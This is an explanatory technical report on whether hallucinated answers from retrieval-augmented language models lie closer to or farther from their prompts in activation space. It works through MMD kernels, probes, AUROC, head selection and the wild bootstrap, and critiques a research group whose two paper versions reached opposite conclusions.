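# How hallucinated and grounded answers differ inside a language model

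## What are researchers comparing when they compare hallucinated and grounded answers?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. Many applications give the model documents along with a question and ask it to answer from them. When a search step fetches the documents first, engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG makes invented content less common but doesn't eliminate it. An answer is grounded when the supplied documents support what it states, and hallucinated when it contains something they contradict or don't support.

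A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces each token, and researchers have asked whether grounded and hallucinated answers also differ there. Part of the interest is practical, since a detector that uses activations could flag a bad answer quickly and with little computation. Researchers have also asked whether hallucinated answers lie geometrically closer to the prompt than grounded ones, or further away, where the prompt is all the instructions, questions and documents the model receives before it answers. Published measurements disagree, and one research group has reported both results from the same data.

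### Unsupported by the source, or false about the world

The word "hallucination" covers two faults that often occur together and need not. A small invented case separates them. Suppose the source text, meaning the passage the model must answer from, reads:

Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Lyon. In June she took 14 kilograms of honey from two hives. She sells it in the bakery on Saturdays.

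The question is "Where does Ada keep her bees?" Take the passage to be accurate, and consider four answers.

| Answer | Kind | Supported by the passage | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Lyon. | Grounded | Yes | Yes |
| Her hives sit on top of a bread shop in Lyon. | Grounded but reworded | Yes | Yes |
| Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Lyon, where the Rhône meets the Saône. | Unsupported but true | Not the rivers | Yes |
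| Ada keeps her bees on the roof of a bakery in Lyon, where the Rhône meets the Seine. | Unsupported and false | Not the rivers | No |

The Saône answer is geographically correct, but it still counts as hallucinated because the passage mentions no river. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) describes hallucinations in this sense as "not necessarily factually incorrect, only ungrounded". The paper also distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as an answer that put the hives in the bakery's cellar would. The source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic ones, such as both river answers.

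Other papers define hallucination differently. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts content that conflicts with the source or cannot be verified against factual knowledge, which combines the two faults. *HalluLens* (2025) treats factuality and hallucination as separate but overlapping problems. The definition affects how researchers can interpret a measurement. The activations for the Saône answer should resemble those for the grounded answers if they track truth, or those for the Seine answer if they track support from the source.

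### How a prompt becomes hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Two models recur throughout this literature, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. According to *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024), the smaller model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, and the larger has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per hidden state.

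Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. The attention sublayer goes first and brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It consists of many attention heads working side by side, and each head produces its own output vector for every token. In the notation of Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, slightly simplified, the output of one head for token *i* is

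e_i = Σ_j α_ij · W x_j

Here x_j is the hidden state of token *j* from the layer below, and W is a matrix learned in training. The weight α_ij sets how much token *j* contributes to token *i*. For a given *i*, the weights add up to 1, and in the models discussed here they are zero for tokens after *i*. When the model has written "on the roof of a bakery in" and is predicting the next word, a head that puts most of its weight on "Lyon" in the passage carries information from that word to the current position.

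The feed-forward sublayer then makes the other addition. It works on each token's vector separately and brings in nothing directly from other positions. CH-Wang and colleagues cite evidence that these sublayers store factual associations, since researchers have changed the facts a model gives about a person or thing by editing the weights there. If so, attention could bring in "Lyon" from the passage, while the feed-forward sublayers would supply "Saône" from what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge). This simplifies how real models work, but it is a useful first approximation.

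Because the zero weights prevent later tokens from affecting earlier ones, the prompt's hidden states are the same whichever answer follows. The hidden states for two answers to the same prompt can therefore differ only at the answer tokens.

### Where and how researchers record activations

Some researchers record the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The model has processed the whole prompt by then but generated none of the answer, so this state can show only what the model is set to do. Others record answer tokens. Duan and colleagues use the last one as a summary of all the text up to that point, while CH-Wang and colleagues use every answer token to locate the faulty words. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) averages the hidden states of all answer tokens at one layer near the middle of the model. Oblovatny and colleagues record the output vectors of individual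 attention heads before the model combines them.

Averaging over an answer's tokens is convenient, but it dilutes the effect of a short error. A faulty phrase of five tokens makes up half of a ten-token answer but under 2% of a 267-token one. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) report that hallucinations were harder to distinguish in longer answers with every detection method they tried, and they also attribute this to dilution.

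Researchers can record a model's hidden states after an answer has been written. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, so they can run the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass and store the states. This is called teacher forcing, or "forced decoding" in CH-Wang and colleagues' paper. The pass recovers the states the model went through while writing only if the model wrote the answer itself. Duan and colleagues instead gave Llama 2 models correct and incorrect answers from published test sets. They therefore measured how Llama 2 processes a false answer it reads, which may differ from what happens when it produces one.

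Rathmayr and colleagues run the source text, question and finished answer through a separate "observer" model, which generates no text itself. One detector can therefore serve any answering model, including those whose activations are inaccessible. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) use "teacher-forced" differently, to describe a test set built with the answer text inside the prompt. In this report, the term always means running finished text through a model.

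### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as "hallucinated", from activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If a probe does well on new answers, the activations contain something correlated with the label. The model may not use that information, however, and the hallucinated answers could lie either nearer to the prompt than the grounded ones or further from it, because a classifier can separate two groups along any direction.

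Researchers usually evaluate both probes and distances by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one. Suppose the score is an answer's distance from the prompt, and two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.5 while three grounded ones score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three grounded answers, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than two of them. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

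Putting a minus sign before every score reverses the ranking, so only one pair in six comes out right and the AUROC drops to 0.17, though the scores carry the same information. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, but one far below 0.5 means there is a real difference in the opposite direction from the one assumed. For example, if hallucinated answers were assumed to lie farther from the prompt, an AUROC of 0.17 for that distance would be good evidence that they lie nearer to it.

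Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of four open-weight observer models (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5). The probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on a test set of 2,700 answers. When the researchers asked the same models whether any part of the answer lacked support, the replies gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. The hidden states therefore held information that was missing from the models' own verdicts. Probe results generally call for some caution, because a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. Before the team limited their probes' capacity, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training answers than on new ones. Compressing each hidden state to 512 numbers cut the gap to about 0.01.

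### The test sets

Most of the measurements use one of a few collections of labelled answers. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to ordinary use. Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, and three sizes of Llama 2) each answered 2,965 prompts, giving 17,790 answers. The tasks are answering questions, summarizing news, and writing short descriptions of businesses from structured data. The question-answering prompts use 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a search data set, each with three retrieved passages.

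Two trained annotators independently marked the unsupported words in every answer. They agreed on whether an answer contained any in 91.8% of cases, and on which words were unsupported in 78.8%. Content that may be true but does not appear in the source counts as hallucinated, so the Saône answer would count. An extra tag lets users treat such cases separately. In question answering, unsupported additions far outnumber contradictions. GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 answers and Llama 2 7B in 510. *LUMINA* (2025) also uses a later extension with annotated answers from Llama 3 8B.

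SQuAD and CoQA began as reading-comprehension tests with reference answers. CoQA is conversational, so its prompts contain earlier questions and answers as well as a passage. Bazarova and colleagues had open-weight models generate new answers to the questions, then labelled them mostly automatically. An answer counts as grounded if it exactly matches a reference answer. It counts as hallucinated if it shares few words with any reference, contains none of the references, and GPT-4o also labels it hallucinated. Answers in between are excluded from both groups. The bread-shop answer about Ada could not count as grounded under this rule, however faithful it is, because its wording differs from the reference.

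The team checked GPT-4o's labels against items that three human annotators had all labelled the same way. Its accuracy, averaged over five versions of the instructions, was 0.81 on CoQA and 0.85 on SQuAD, so the labels are decent but include a fair number of mistakes.

HaluEval uses synthetic hallucinations, which are written on purpose. For its 10,000 question-answering items, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a Wikipedia passage, a question and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer no more than about five words longer than the right one. For a question about a politician's party, the right answer is "Conservative" and the wrong one is "Labour Party". The hallucinations in RAGTruth are organic, meaning that the models made these errors without being asked to.

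The collections also differ in length. Oblovatny and colleagues give averages for three answering models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B):

| Test set | Who labelled the answers | Prompt, tokens | Answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | Human annotators | 431–447 | 143–267 |
| SQuAD, annotated version | Word matching and GPT-4o | 256–292 | 17–34 |
| CoQA, annotated version | Word matching and GPT-4o | 523–548 | 9–10 |

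A CoQA answer has about ten vectors to compare with more than five hundred from its prompt, and any estimate from ten vectors is rough. Length can also look like a sign of hallucination. Rathmayr and colleagues ranked RAGTruth answers by length alone, which gave an AUROC of 0.712 in question answering and was close to guessing on the other two tasks. A distance that rises or falls with the number of tokens will pick up some of that effect, regardless of what it measures about the source.

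### Two simple expectations

Oblovatny and colleagues make the more obvious guess, that a hallucinated answer's activations should lie further from the prompt's because the answer adds something the source does not contain. They compare this to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a sentence with new or contrary information does not follow. The Seine answer fits this reasoning well enough, since its last six words have no counterpart in the passage.

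The opposite guess is that hallucinated answers stay closer to the prompt than grounded ones. A model that has not worked out the answer may reuse the prompt's wording, while one that has interpreted the prompt correctly may put the point in its own words. "Ada keeps her bees in the bakery on Saturdays" is wrong, even though every word of it comes from the passage. Niu and colleagues give a similar real example. The source recommends having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30, but the model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures.

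Both guesses could be right, but about different errors. Much depends on whether the distance between activations reflects wording more than meaning. If it does, the faithful bread-shop answer will be further from the passage than the Seine answer, which copies twelve of the passage's eighteen words but gets the river wrong.

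## How is the distance between an answer and its prompt measured?

The distance between the bread-shop answer and Ada's passage depends on how researchers reduce several hundred vectors to one number. Oblovatny and colleagues take the output vectors of one attention head and split them into two groups, one from prompt tokens and one from answer tokens. They treat each group as a cloud of points and compute how far apart the two clouds are. In Llama 2 7B, each point has 128 coordinates.

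The comparison does not use the order of the tokens or pair "Lyon" in the answer with "Lyon" in the passage. The distance is between the answer and the whole prompt, not just the source text.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences between the prompt vectors and the answer vectors even when their averages are the same. Comparing only the averages would be simplest, but it would miss differences such as spread. For example, points at −1 and 1 have the same average as points at −10 and 10. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest gap between a function's average over one distribution and its average over the other, across all functions in a chosen class. They limit the class to smooth functions because an unrestricted function could separate any two finite samples, even two from the same distribution.

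With the classes they use, nobody has to search for the best function. The result depends only on a kernel, which is a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two points:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent draws from the prompt's distribution, and y and y′ are independent draws from the answer's. Given *m* prompt vectors and *n* answer vectors, the usual estimate is

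1/(m(m−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − 2/(mn) · Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)

In words, this is the average similarity between two different prompt tokens, plus the average similarity between two different answer tokens, minus twice the average similarity between a prompt token and an answer token. If tokens are as similar to those in the other group as to those in their own, the total is close to zero.

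For example, suppose the points lie on a number line and the kernel is k(x, y) = −|x − y|, so that nearer points count as more similar. The prompt points are at 0 and 2, and the answer points are at 1 and 3. The points in each pair are 2 apart, so each pair has a similarity of −2. The four distances between a prompt point and an answer point are 1, 3, 1 and 1. Their average is 1.5, so the average similarity is −1.5, and subtracting twice that adds 3. The estimate is −2 − 2 + 3 = −1. If the answer points move to 5 and 7, the average distance between prompt and answer points rises to 5 and the estimate becomes −2 − 2 + 10 = 6.

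The estimated squared distance can be negative, as with the result of −1, although the true squared MMD never is. This can happen because the estimate leaves out each point's comparison with itself. Each point is at distance 0 from itself, so including these comparisons makes each cloud look tighter and changes the two results to 1 and 8. Gretton and colleagues explain that this version is never negative but is too high on average. The version without self-comparisons is unbiased. When both clouds come from the same distribution, its average over many samples is zero, so some of the estimates must be negative. A result of −1 means that the points show no sign of a difference.

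The toy kernel has an established precedent, though it may look too crude for the theory. *Energy distances* are an older family of statistics computed from average distances between points, and *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2013) proves that they are MMDs with kernels derived from those distances.

### What the kernel treats as close

In the June 2025 version of their paper, Oblovatny and colleagues used a close relative of the toy kernel, −‖x − y‖^q, which is minus the distance between two vectors raised to a power *q*. Their revision of February 2026 uses a Laplacian kernel instead:

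k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖₁ / σ)

Here ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and σ is the median distance between points when both clouds are pooled. The similarity is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they get farther apart.

In the toy case, the Laplacian kernel gives −0.31 for the overlapping clouds and 0.60 for the separated ones. The two kernels differ more at long range. Moving the answer points out to 500 and 502 raises the first kernel's result from 6 to 996, but the Laplacian result only to 1.26, so a few extreme vectors have less influence on the Laplacian result. Doubling every vector would leave it unchanged, because σ comes from the same prompt and answer.

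Gretton and colleagues report that, with unlimited data, a Laplacian kernel would detect any difference between two distributions. With limited samples, the choice of kernel affects which differences are detected. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) explain in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* that a kernel that compares pixels does reasonably well at finding pixel-level shifts in simple, aligned images, but would need huge samples to find differences in what more complex photographs depict. Something similar probably holds for activations. A general-purpose kernel responds most to whatever moves the vectors most, and that could be wording, or the change from reading instructions to writing a reply, more than whether the source supports the answer.

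### Other distances between the clouds

The June 2025 paper also reports results for three alternatives to MMD. The Sinkhorn divergence, from optimal transport theory, measures how far the points of one cloud must move, on average, to form the other, with some smoothing to speed up the calculation. The mean Euclidean distance is the average straight-line distance between prompt points and answer points. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. The table shows each measure's value for the toy case (without the Sinkhorn smoothing) and the AUROCs that Oblovatny and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth question answering.

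| Measure | Answer at 1 and 3 | Answer at 5 and 7 | AUROC, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn divergence | 1 | 5 | 0.752 |
| MMD | −1 | 6 | 0.741 |
| Mean Euclidean distance | 1.5 | 5 | 0.718 |
| Hausdorff distance | 1 | 5 | 0.517 |

The Hausdorff distance does little better than guessing, probably because one unusual token among hundreds can determine its value. The other three perform similarly. The mean Euclidean distance compares tokens only across the two clouds and ignores how spread out each cloud is, so the two within-cloud terms of MMD seem to have added little here.

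The Sinkhorn divergence lost its small lead in a later study by two members of the same group and a colleague. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, July 2026) followed the earlier protocol to test Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on three data sets. The Sinkhorn divergence scored 0.06 to 0.13 lower than MMD in five of the six combinations of model and data set. On RAGTruth question answering with Llama 2 7B, it scored only 0.51.

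The paper's own measure, ASK-NN, pools the two clouds and counts the prompt points whose nearest neighbour is another prompt point. In the toy case, the count is 0 when the clouds overlap and 2 when they are apart. ASK-NN scored higher than MMD in five of the six combinations, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.78, though most of the gaps are no larger than the reported margins of error.

Zakharov and colleagues designed the count around the prompt because prompts and answers often differ greatly in length. The count still gives little information when the answer is very short, as their formula for the count expected by chance shows. For Llama 2 7B on CoQA, the average prompt has 546 tokens and the average answer has 10. At those lengths, if the prompt and answer points came from the same distribution, about 536 of the 546 prompt points would have another prompt point as their nearest neighbour.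 Complete separation would raise the count by only 10.

### MMD between repeated answers

The hallucination detector *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) uses MMD to compare an answer with other answers the model gives to the same question, rather than with the prompt. It samples five answers at each of ten temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks its next token. It then turns each whole answer into one vector and plots the MMD between the original answer and the samples as the temperature rises. Mitsuzawa and Garreau expect the MMD to rise steadily for a correct answer and to dip sharply before rising for a hallucinated one.

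The best version for each model reached an AUROC of 0.624 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.637 on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.754 on Gemma 3 4B. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, no version exceeded 0.587 with Mistral 7B, while an older method that compares the meanings of sampled answers reached 0.828. These questions come without a source text, and a hallucination here is an answer that is false about the world. Such results are about how stable an answer is, so they aren't evidence for either view of how close hallucinated answers are to the prompt.

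### One head or a whole layer

A layer's hidden state sums many contributions, so it may hide a difference that appears in only a few attention heads. The June 2025 results from Oblovatny and colleagues fit this idea. On CoQA with Llama 2 7B, they obtained an AUROC of 0.886 from selected heads and 0.614 from selected layers.

The revised paper repeats the comparison with the new scores, on four data sets and three models. Heads did better than layers in ten of the twelve combinations, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. The gap was widest for Llama 2 7B on SQuAD, at 0.78 against 0.55. On RAGTruth the gap was small for the two 7B models, at 0.64 against 0.63 for Llama and 0.69 against 0.67 for Mistral. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads and only 32 layers, so part of the advantage may come from having more candidates to choose from. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the advantage, since the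 researchers chose the heads on one set of answers and tested them on another.

To choose heads, the team uses a set of labelled answers. For each head, they take the average score of the hallucinated answers and subtract the average score of the grounded ones. They rank the heads by this difference and keep the top one to six, whichever number works best. The detector therefore depends on labels, even though the distance needs no training.

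The researchers also tried choosing heads without hallucination labels, using collections of sentence pairs labelled for natural language inference instead. For Mistral 7B on SQuAD, heads chosen with SNLI gave an AUROC of 0.86, while heads chosen with MNLI, a similar collection, gave 0.41. So the same model and test set can give opposite rankings depending on which heads are used to measure the distance.

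### Kernels trained on labelled answers

Researchers can also train the kernel. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) introduced a version in which a neural network transforms the points before the kernel compares them. The kernel is trained for a statistical test of whether two samples differ. Wei and colleagues explain that the training aims to maximize the ratio of squared MMD to the estimate's standard deviation, and that researchers then run the test on data not used in training.

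In June 2025, Oblovatny and colleagues adapted deep kernels to a different goal. They trained a kernel on prompts with answers labelled hallucinated or grounded, to widen the gap between the two groups' distances from the prompt. This makes sense for a detector, but it means the trained distances can't be used to tell which group was originally closer to the prompt.

For example, if the prompt is at (0, 0), a hallucinated answer at (3, 1) and a grounded answer at (1, 3) are both about 3.2 away from it. A kernel that doubles the first coordinate increases the hallucinated answer's distance to about 6.1 and the grounded answer's to about 3.6. Doubling the second coordinate instead swaps those distances. Both kernels separate the answers equally well, and the training objective determines which one is learned.

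If a trained kernel also works on new answers, that shows the activations differ in some consistent way, as a successful probe does. To learn the direction of the difference, researchers need a kernel fixed before they look at the labels. Using the labels to choose heads can also bias the measured direction, though less severely, because ranking heads by signed difference favours those that match the direction the researchers assumed.

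### From a distance to a p-value

In February 2026 the team replaced the raw distance score with one based on a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if both clouds came from the same distribution. To estimate it, the researchers need to know how large the distance gets by chance.

A common test is to pool the token vectors, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the distance many times. This treats the tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens in a text have related vectors. A hundred related tokens hold less information than a hundred independent ones, so real distances vary more than the shuffled ones. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, warn that shuffling therefore produces too many false alarms on sequences, and offer the wild bootstrap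 as a remedy.

The wild bootstrap leaves every token in place and gives it a random weight. In the version that Oblovatny and colleagues use, each weight depends partly on the one before:

W_t = ρ · W_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²) · ε_t, with ρ = exp(−1/ℓ)

Here ε_t is a fresh random number from a normal distribution, and ℓ sets how far the dependence between weights reaches. The researchers set ℓ to 1, which makes ρ about 0.37. The weights of adjacent tokens then have a correlation of 0.37, which drops to 0.14 for tokens two places apart and 0.05 for tokens three apart. The researchers shift the weights to average zero within each cloud, multiply every similarity in the MMD estimate by the weights of its two tokens, and recompute the sum. Because the weights are randomly positive or negative, they cancel any consistent difference between the clouds and leave only chance variation.

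They repeat this 2,048 times with new weights. To get the p-value, they count the resampled distances that equal or exceed the observed one, add one, and divide by 2,049. The head's score is 1 minus the p-value, and the final score is the average over the selected heads. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2,049, or about 0.0005, so all answers whose distance exceeds every resampled distance at a given head get the same score there.

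The change helped in 11 of 15 combinations of model and data set. On RAGTruth question answering, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.56 to 0.65 for Llama 2 13B. The correlated weights made less difference. Shuffling gave an AUROC within about 0.03 of the wild bootstrap's in eight of nine comparisons, and a higher one in one of those eight. The exception was Llama 2 7B on SQuAD, where shuffling reached 0.65 and the wild bootstrap 0.78.

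Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that the error rates of their test approach the intended values as the samples grow. This does not support the claim by Oblovatny and colleagues that the p-value makes the test valid without very large samples. The proof also assumes that each sequence has stable statistics throughout, that dependence between tokens fades quickly with distance, that the two sequences are independent of each other, and that ℓ increases with sample size. The last two assumptions fail here, because the model computes every answer token from the prompt and Oblovatny and colleagues keep ℓ at 1 for all lengths. A detector can still rank answers well with inexact p-values, but a score of 0.95 does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

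### Are answers of different lengths comparable?

The team also used the p-value to make scores comparable across texts of different lengths. Short answers have noisier distances, and the p-value accounts for this by comparing each distance with the chance variation for its own prompt and answer.

But p-values also depend on sample size. The results of Wei and colleagues imply that, for large samples of independent points from the same distribution, the chance variation in squared MMD is proportional to 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are the sample sizes, here the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer. The smaller sample contributes most to this sum, so making the prompt longer than the answer can at most halve the variation. For a 446-token prompt, the sum is 0.0122 with a 100-token answer and 0.0056 with a 300-token one, so the longer answer needs less than half the squared MMD to get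 the same p-value. Tokens aren't independent, so the ratio will differ in practice, but the longer answer should still need a smaller distance.

Wei and colleagues also point out that if a kernel registers any real difference between two distributions, the test will detect it once the samples are large enough. Prompts and answers differ for reasons unrelated to hallucination, since a prompt contains instructions and documents and an answer contains a reply. A long grounded answer can therefore score high because it has enough tokens for the test to detect this ordinary difference clearly. The score depends on the amount of text as well as the distance between the two distributions.

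This could distort the results on RAGTruth question answering, where answer length alone partly predicts hallucination. Length may explain part of the AUROC improvement there from 0.55 to 0.64, but it probably doesn't account for all the gains. On RAGTruth's news summaries, where length alone predicted hallucination about as well as guessing, using the p-value still raised AUROC by 0.07 for each of the three models, although the best reached only 0.60. On CoQA, where answers are very short, it helped Mistral 7B slightly but lowered the AUROC of Llama 2 7B from 0.74 to 0.68. Comparing raw distances and p-values on answers of equal length would show how much of the improvement comes from reducing noise and how much from length.

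## Do hallucinated answers lie closer to the prompt or further away?

Published results conflict on whether hallucinated answers lie closer to the prompt or further away than grounded ones, and the direction depends partly on which attention heads researchers measure. In June 2025, Oblovatny and colleagues reported that hallucinated answers deviate less from their prompts than grounded answers do. They took this as a sign that hallucinations often reword the prompt without much reasoning. In the paper's February 2026 version, they reported that hallucinated answers deviate more. That version does not mention the earlier finding or explain the change. The journal *Zapiski Nauchnykh Seminarov POMI* published the paper under its revised title in 2026.

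The two versions almost certainly use the same answers, so new data cannot explain the reversal. Both use Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, and for each model the counts of hallucinated and grounded answers are the same in both versions. For example, both have 497 hallucinated and 474 grounded answers from Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth question answering, 357 and 235 on SQuAD, and 375 of each on CoQA.

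### Each version chose heads that matched its conclusion

Both versions measure the distance at a few attention heads, which the researchers choose using labelled answers. In 2025 they ranked the heads by how well a smaller distance predicted hallucination, measured by AUROC, so a head ranked high if hallucinated answers were closer to the prompt. In 2026 they ranked them by the hallucinated answers' average score minus the grounded answers', so a head ranked high if hallucinated answers were further away. They adapted the 2026 rule from Bazarova and colleagues, who detect hallucinations from weak connections between an answer and its prompt in the model's attention patterns.

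An invented model with four heads shows what follows:

| Head | AUROC if a larger distance signals hallucination | AUROC if a smaller distance does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The 2025 rule would choose head D, and the 2026 rule would almost certainly choose head A. Researchers using either rule could correctly report an AUROC of 0.75 for the head they chose. But the middle column averages 0.51, so the model as a whole shows hardly any tendency in either direction.

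In 2026 Oblovatny and colleagues wrote that their experiments confirmed the expected increase in distance. But they chose the attention heads because those heads showed an increase, so the result can confirm only that such heads exist. The same objection applies to the decrease they reported in 2025.

### Could both results be luck?

Selection can produce an impressive score from nothing. The 2026 study used a validation set of 100 answers, so suppose that researchers rank heads on 50 hallucinated and 50 grounded answers, and that no head carries any information about hallucination. Each head's AUROC then varies around 0.5 by chance. With *h* hallucinated and *g* grounded answers, its standard deviation is

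√((h + g + 1) / (12·h·g))

which is about 0.058 for 50 of each. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head should reach 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.058, or about 0.69. The worst should fall to about 0.31, which becomes 0.69 if a smaller distance counts as the sign of hallucination. Pure noise would therefore supply a good-looking head for either theory. (Heads in a real model are partly redundant, so the best noise score would usually be somewhat lower.)

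On new answers, all of these heads would fall back to 0.5. Luck on one set of answers does not carry over to another, so scores on answers kept out of the selection are a fair test of whether the chosen heads register anything real. These are the scores on RAGTruth question answering, using MMD with an untrained kernel:

| Model | 2025: smaller distance signals hallucination | 2026: larger distance does |
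|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.741 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.772 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.768 | 0.65 |

The 2025 version uses RAGTruth's original split, in which Niu and colleagues set aside 150 prompts per task for testing. With about 150 answers per model, the standard deviation of a score under chance is close to 0.05, and the 2025 scores are all about five standard deviations or more above 0.5. The 2026 version tested on a quarter of the data, about 240 answers per model, and its scores are roughly four to five standard deviations above 0.5. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either set of results. Each model seems to have some heads where hallucinated answers are closer to the prompt and others where they are further away, or else the two versions' methods measure the same heads differently.

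### Is one direction stronger?

The 2025 scores are higher by 0.08 to 0.12. For a rough idea of what this could mean, suppose that both versions used the same distance and each found the most extreme heads. The three scores average 0.76 in 2025 and 0.66 in 2026. If the AUROCs of 1,024 heads followed a bell curve, with a larger distance indicating hallucination, the two averages would fit a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.065. Hallucinated answers would then be closer to the prompt at nearly four in five heads.

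However, the bell curve is only an assumption. The same two averages would fit a model in which hallucinated answers lie slightly further from the prompt in most heads and much closer in a few. The selected heads come from the ends of the distribution, so we can infer little from them about the middle.

With raw distances instead of p-values, the 2026 paper's AUROC on RAGTruth question answering was 0.67 for Mistral 7B, 0.55 for Llama 2 7B and 0.56 for Llama 2 13B. The two Llama scores are barely better than guessing. The heads from the 2025 paper, also using raw distances, reached 0.741 and 0.768 on those models in the opposite direction. For the two Llama models on this task, the evidence is therefore stronger that hallucinated answers lie closer to the prompt.

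SQuAD and CoQA give much better support for "further". The raw distance reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.92 on SQuAD and 0.70 to 0.85 on CoQA. Since the raw distance points the same way as the p-value, the p-value did not by itself cause the reversal. But the labels for both data sets came from an automatic procedure that used GPT-4o, and they are probably less reliable than RAGTruth's human annotations.

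### The kernel and the score also changed

Opposite selection rules would be enough to produce opposite conclusions, but the team also changed several other things between versions, including the kernel. The earlier kernel was minus the distance raised to a power, and the later one was a Laplacian. This change could reverse the direction at a single head.

Suppose again that the vectors are points on a line, with prompt points at 0 and 2. A hallucinated answer has points at 10 and 12, and a grounded answer has points at 20 and 40. With a power of 1 for the 2025 kernel, the squared MMD estimates are:

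| Answer | 2025 kernel | Laplacian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, at 10 and 12 | 16 | 0.94 |
| Grounded, at 20 and 40 | 36 | 0.74 |

The hallucinated answer is closer to the prompt under the 2025 kernel and further away under the Laplacian one. The 2025 kernel responds mainly to how far the grounded answer is from the prompt. Under the Laplacian kernel, extra distance adds little once the points are well apart, and the grounded answer's measured distance falls because its two points are so unlike each other. Real attention heads could behave this way if grounded answers are both further from the prompt and more varied internally. Finding out how often that happens would require computing both kernels at the same heads.

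The new score may also have changed which heads the team selected. The 2026 score, 1 minus the p-value, has a maximum just below 1. At a head where every answer differs plainly from its prompt, all the scores are near that maximum, so the average for hallucinated answers can't be much higher than the average for grounded ones, even if the raw distances differ a lot. The 2026 rule therefore favours heads where some grounded answers are hard to distinguish from the prompt. The 2025 rule used raw distances and had no such limit.

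The data split matters less. The 2026 results are averages over five random splits, although an appendix still describes the original RAGTruth split. A different split could shift a score by several hundredths, especially with only 150 test answers, but it would not turn a score of 0.77 in one direction into 0.69 in the opposite direction.

### Gaps in the 2026 results

The larger distances for hallucinated answers almost disappear on RAGTruth's news summaries. With the p-value score and heads chosen on labelled answers, the AUROC was 0.60 for Mistral 7B, 0.55 for Llama 2 13B and 0.53 for Llama 2 7B. The two Llama scores are within about one standard deviation of guessing, so they don't establish that those models' hallucinated summaries lie further from the prompt. With raw distances, the Llama scores were 0.48 and 0.46, which if anything suggests that hallucinated summaries lie closer.

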